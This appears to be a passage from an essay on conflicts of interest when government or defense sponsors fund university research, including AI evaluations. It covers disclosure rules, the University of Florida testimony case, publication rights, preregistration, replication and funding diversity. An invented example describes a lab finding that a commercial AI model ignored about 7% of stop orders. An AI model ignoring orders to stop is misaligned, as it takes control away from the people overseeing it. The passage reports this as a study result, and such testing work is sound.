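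A university could extend its own conflict-of-interest policy to government sponsors, but it would need to define a conflict narrowly. If any defense money counted, nearly every large research university would have a conflict all the time, and people would stop paying attention to the declarations. The policy could instead require a declaration only when a project evaluates a system that its sponsor uses or plans to buy, and the university receives or is seeking a lot of money from that sponsor.

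A presumption against such projects could also backfire, because few labs can do the work and the military might end up relying on the manufacturer's tests. The University of Rochester's policy on medical research has a useful exception that strengthens the case for going ahead despite a conflict if the university's researchers or facilities are essential and not readily available elsewhere.

### Disclosing foreign ties

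Researchers must also fill in research-security forms, which have a different purpose. The HHS Office of Inspector General has described concerns that some NIH-funded researchers failed to report substantial support from foreign governments and other organizations. According to the AAMC, the NIH reviews researchers' other funding separately from their financial conflicts to check that they haven't promised the same time or proposed the same work twice.

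A Pentagon grant may therefore appear on a form without anyone asking whether it could influence the researcher's judgment. Under the health rule, a $6,000 lecture fee from a university in Shanghai would count as a significant interest, but the same fee from the Pentagon would not. This distinction makes sense for finding hidden foreign influence, but it doesn't address a university's dependence on its own government.

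### How Florida used its conflict rules against professors

In 2021 the University of Florida used its conflict-of-interest policy to stop three political science professors, Sharon Austin, Michael McDonald and Daniel Smith, from testifying against the state. They had agreed to serve as expert witnesses for groups challenging a new election law. The university told Smith that activities that might conflict with the state's executive branch "create a conflict for the University of Florida," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Preliminary Injunction* (2022).

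After the refusals became national news, the university said the professors could testify if they did it unpaid and on their own time. But it had already turned down a professor of pediatrics who wanted to testify for free in a case about masks for children. Mainstreet Daily News' *UF testimony reversal caps tumultuous week* reported that on November 5 the university's president reversed the decision on the three political scientists, and that they sued the university the same day.

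The university relied heavily on state money. In September 2021 the president had warned the faculty senate that criticizing the state's response to COVID-19 would "fracture the relationship" with the government. Judge Mark Walker noted that no evidence showed anyone in state government had ordered the refusals. Administrators seem to have acted on what they thought the state wanted. A university might do the same to protect its relationship with the Pentagon.

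The university then adopted a "strong presumption" in favor of letting professors testify, but it could still stop them to protect an important interest of its own. In January 2022 Walker blocked it from using the policy in cases involving the state. He found that no standards guided the university's discretion, according to the Ocala Gazette's *Judge blocks UF policy in scathing decision*. That October the university agreed not to consider the viewpoint or content of employees' speech when checking for conflicts of interest. WUFT's *UF professors say high-profile lawsuit now 'moot'* (2022) reports that this was the commitment the professors had wanted.

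The professors' victory is a limited precedent. The case ended without a final judgment, and an appeals court later threw out an award of more than $372,000 for their legal fees, according to WFTV's *Federal appeals court reverses ruling on University of Florida's legal fees*. Their victory also relied on the First Amendment, which restricts public universities but not private ones such as MIT and Stanford.

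The university's dependence on the state gave Florida's administrators a conflict of interest, but they treated it as the professors' conflict. A good policy would have kept the administrators out of the decision. A university that adds government sponsors to its conflict rules should therefore include Florida's later wording on viewpoint. Otherwise, an administrator could cite a defense contract to stop a professor from testifying that a military AI system is unsafe.

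### A hypothetical lab

The following case is invented. A university lab has a one-year, $1.2 million defense award to test whether AI models obey orders to stop. One of the models is a commercial product that the sponsor already uses to plan supply deliveries. In the eighth month, the lab finds that this model ignored 70 of 1,000 stop orders. The university is preparing a bid to renew the award, and two postdoctoral researchers will probably lose their jobs if the bid fails.

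The researchers disclosed their financial interests before the award began. The professor accurately reported no significant interests. One postdoc reported $8,000 in consulting fees from the model's developer, and the university moved the postdoc to another part of the project. The form covered private money, but nobody had to report that the university would be seeking more money from an agency whose system the lab was testing. A committee outside the research office could help by making sure that the people writing the bid for that money have no say over the lab's staff, space or results.

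The lab also registered its test plan before it ran the test. Under the plan, a model fails if it ignores more than 10 orders in 1,000. The model obeyed 93% of the time, which means it ignored about 70 orders in 1,000 and failed. Without the plan, the team might have called it "generally reliable," which would have sounded better in the bid.

For prepublication review, the contract gives the sponsor 30 days to comment, plus another 30 if it can explain how publication would help an attacker. The sponsor says that 100 of the orders were ambiguous and asks the lab to leave out the exact wording that most often made the model carry on. Both points are reasonable, and the lab agrees to withhold the wording and plans to rerun the ambiguous trials. The lab can publish after 60 days whatever the sponsor thinks of the changes. If the contract had required the sponsor's permission, the sponsor could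 have delayed the paper until after the renewal decision or blocked it permanently. Outsiders would not know which of these terms applied unless the university had published the contract.

Before the lab can rerun the trials, the developer withdraws the model, saying that it is retiring that version, which may well be true. The right to publish doesn't give the lab access to the model. But the team kept its records, so it can leave out the ambiguous orders and report that the model ignored 52 of the other 900, or about 6%, which is still a clear failure under the registered plan. A second lab with a civilian sponsor and its own access to the model could check the result if it acts before the version becomes unavailable everywhere. The award could have guaranteed access until the paper came out, but only if the developer had agreed, since a contract between the sponsor and the university doesn't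 bind the developer.

The paper appears in the eleventh month, and the sponsor then declines to renew the award, saying its priorities have changed. Outsiders can't tell whether the test result affected the decision. The contract can't prevent this, because no sponsor has to renew an award. The postdocs keep their jobs only if the lab has another grant or the university promised in advance to pay them for a few months. The result could also have made renewal more likely, since a research agency might well want to fund work on making the model stop.

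### How well the safeguards work

There is little direct evidence on whether conflict-of-interest policies protect research. *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools and Teaching Hospitals* (Fabbri, Hone and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies of these policies, none of which had measured whether the policies changed the research. For most of the safeguards in the hypothetical case, the evidence consists of indirect comparisons and individual examples.

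A right to publish after a short, fixed review is probably the most valuable contract term, because it prevents the sponsor from blocking a paper. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the early 1980s suggests that an agency and authors can settle their differences even when the authors make the final decision. The review delays publication by a month or two, and some sponsors will refuse the term and fund work elsewhere. The right doesn't override classification or export law, and it doesn't help when a lab is too nervous to write up a result.

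If universities published their contracts, outsiders could check whether a lab has that right. Much of Epoch AI's trouble over FrontierMath came from terms that the mathematicians and the public couldn't see. Publishing a contract does little harm once the university has removed the sponsor's confidential details, but some readers will trust the lab less when they see who paid, even if the work is good. Doctors reacted this way in the experiment with invented drug trials. A published contract also won't reveal a phone call in which an official hints that a gloomy paper would be unhelpful.

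Medicine provides some evidence for registering test plans in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large government-funded trials on heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials and main outcomes in advance. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

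AI evaluators often learn what to test as they go, so sticking rigidly to a registered plan could make their work worse. They can reduce this problem by labeling later tests as exploratory. A developer could also use a public plan to prepare its model for the test, but a lab can prevent this by filing the plan confidentially and releasing it with the paper. Even with registration, a lab can still choose an easy test when it writes the plan.

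Replication by a lab with another sponsor is the best check on independence of judgment, because it tests the result itself. But a different score proves little if the tests differed, as Epoch's retest of o3 showed. A useful replication needs the same model version and similar computing power, which can be expensive and may require the developer's cooperation. The second lab may also belong to a university that receives a lot of Pentagon money.

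The case for a committee outside the research office rests mainly on expert opinion. The Institute of Medicine found no systematic research on the effects of policies on institutional conflicts of interest. Michigan's experience is not very encouraging either. Its committee of professors in the 1950s doubted the case for weapons research but kept the money. A committee takes up professors' time and can delay projects, and its members usually work for the university they are judging. An outside member with some expertise in AI would help, especially if the committee has to publish its decisions, but no university committee can make a sponsor renew an award.

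If the sponsor in the hypothetical case wanted to test the model with military data, the university could move that restricted work to a separate off-campus laboratory and keep the original study open. But the public might then never learn how the military version performed, even though that result matters most for safety. The university would also still depend on the sponsor's money unless it gave up the laboratory altogether, as MIT did with Draper, and MIT then lost its authority over Draper's research.

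A lab with several funders can more easily survive losing one. In the most cited drug trials, results favored the sponsoring company somewhat less often when it shared the cost with other funders, though the trials may have differed in other ways. Some organizations set formal limits on outside money. In 2006 the Society of General Internal Medicine capped it at 33% of its operating budget, with no more than 5% from any one health care company.

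Such limits can be expensive. The American Academy of Family Physicians calculated in 2006 that giving up all industry money would raise each member's annual dues by about $600, to about $1,000. A university lab has no members to charge, so it would have to write more grant applications or do less research. Grants from three different parts of the Pentagon would not help much if the department had a dispute with the university. The other safeguards can protect research only after someone has agreed to pay for it, but a civilian grant lets a lab keep working on a question that the Pentagon doesn't want to fund, such as whether the military should use a system at all.
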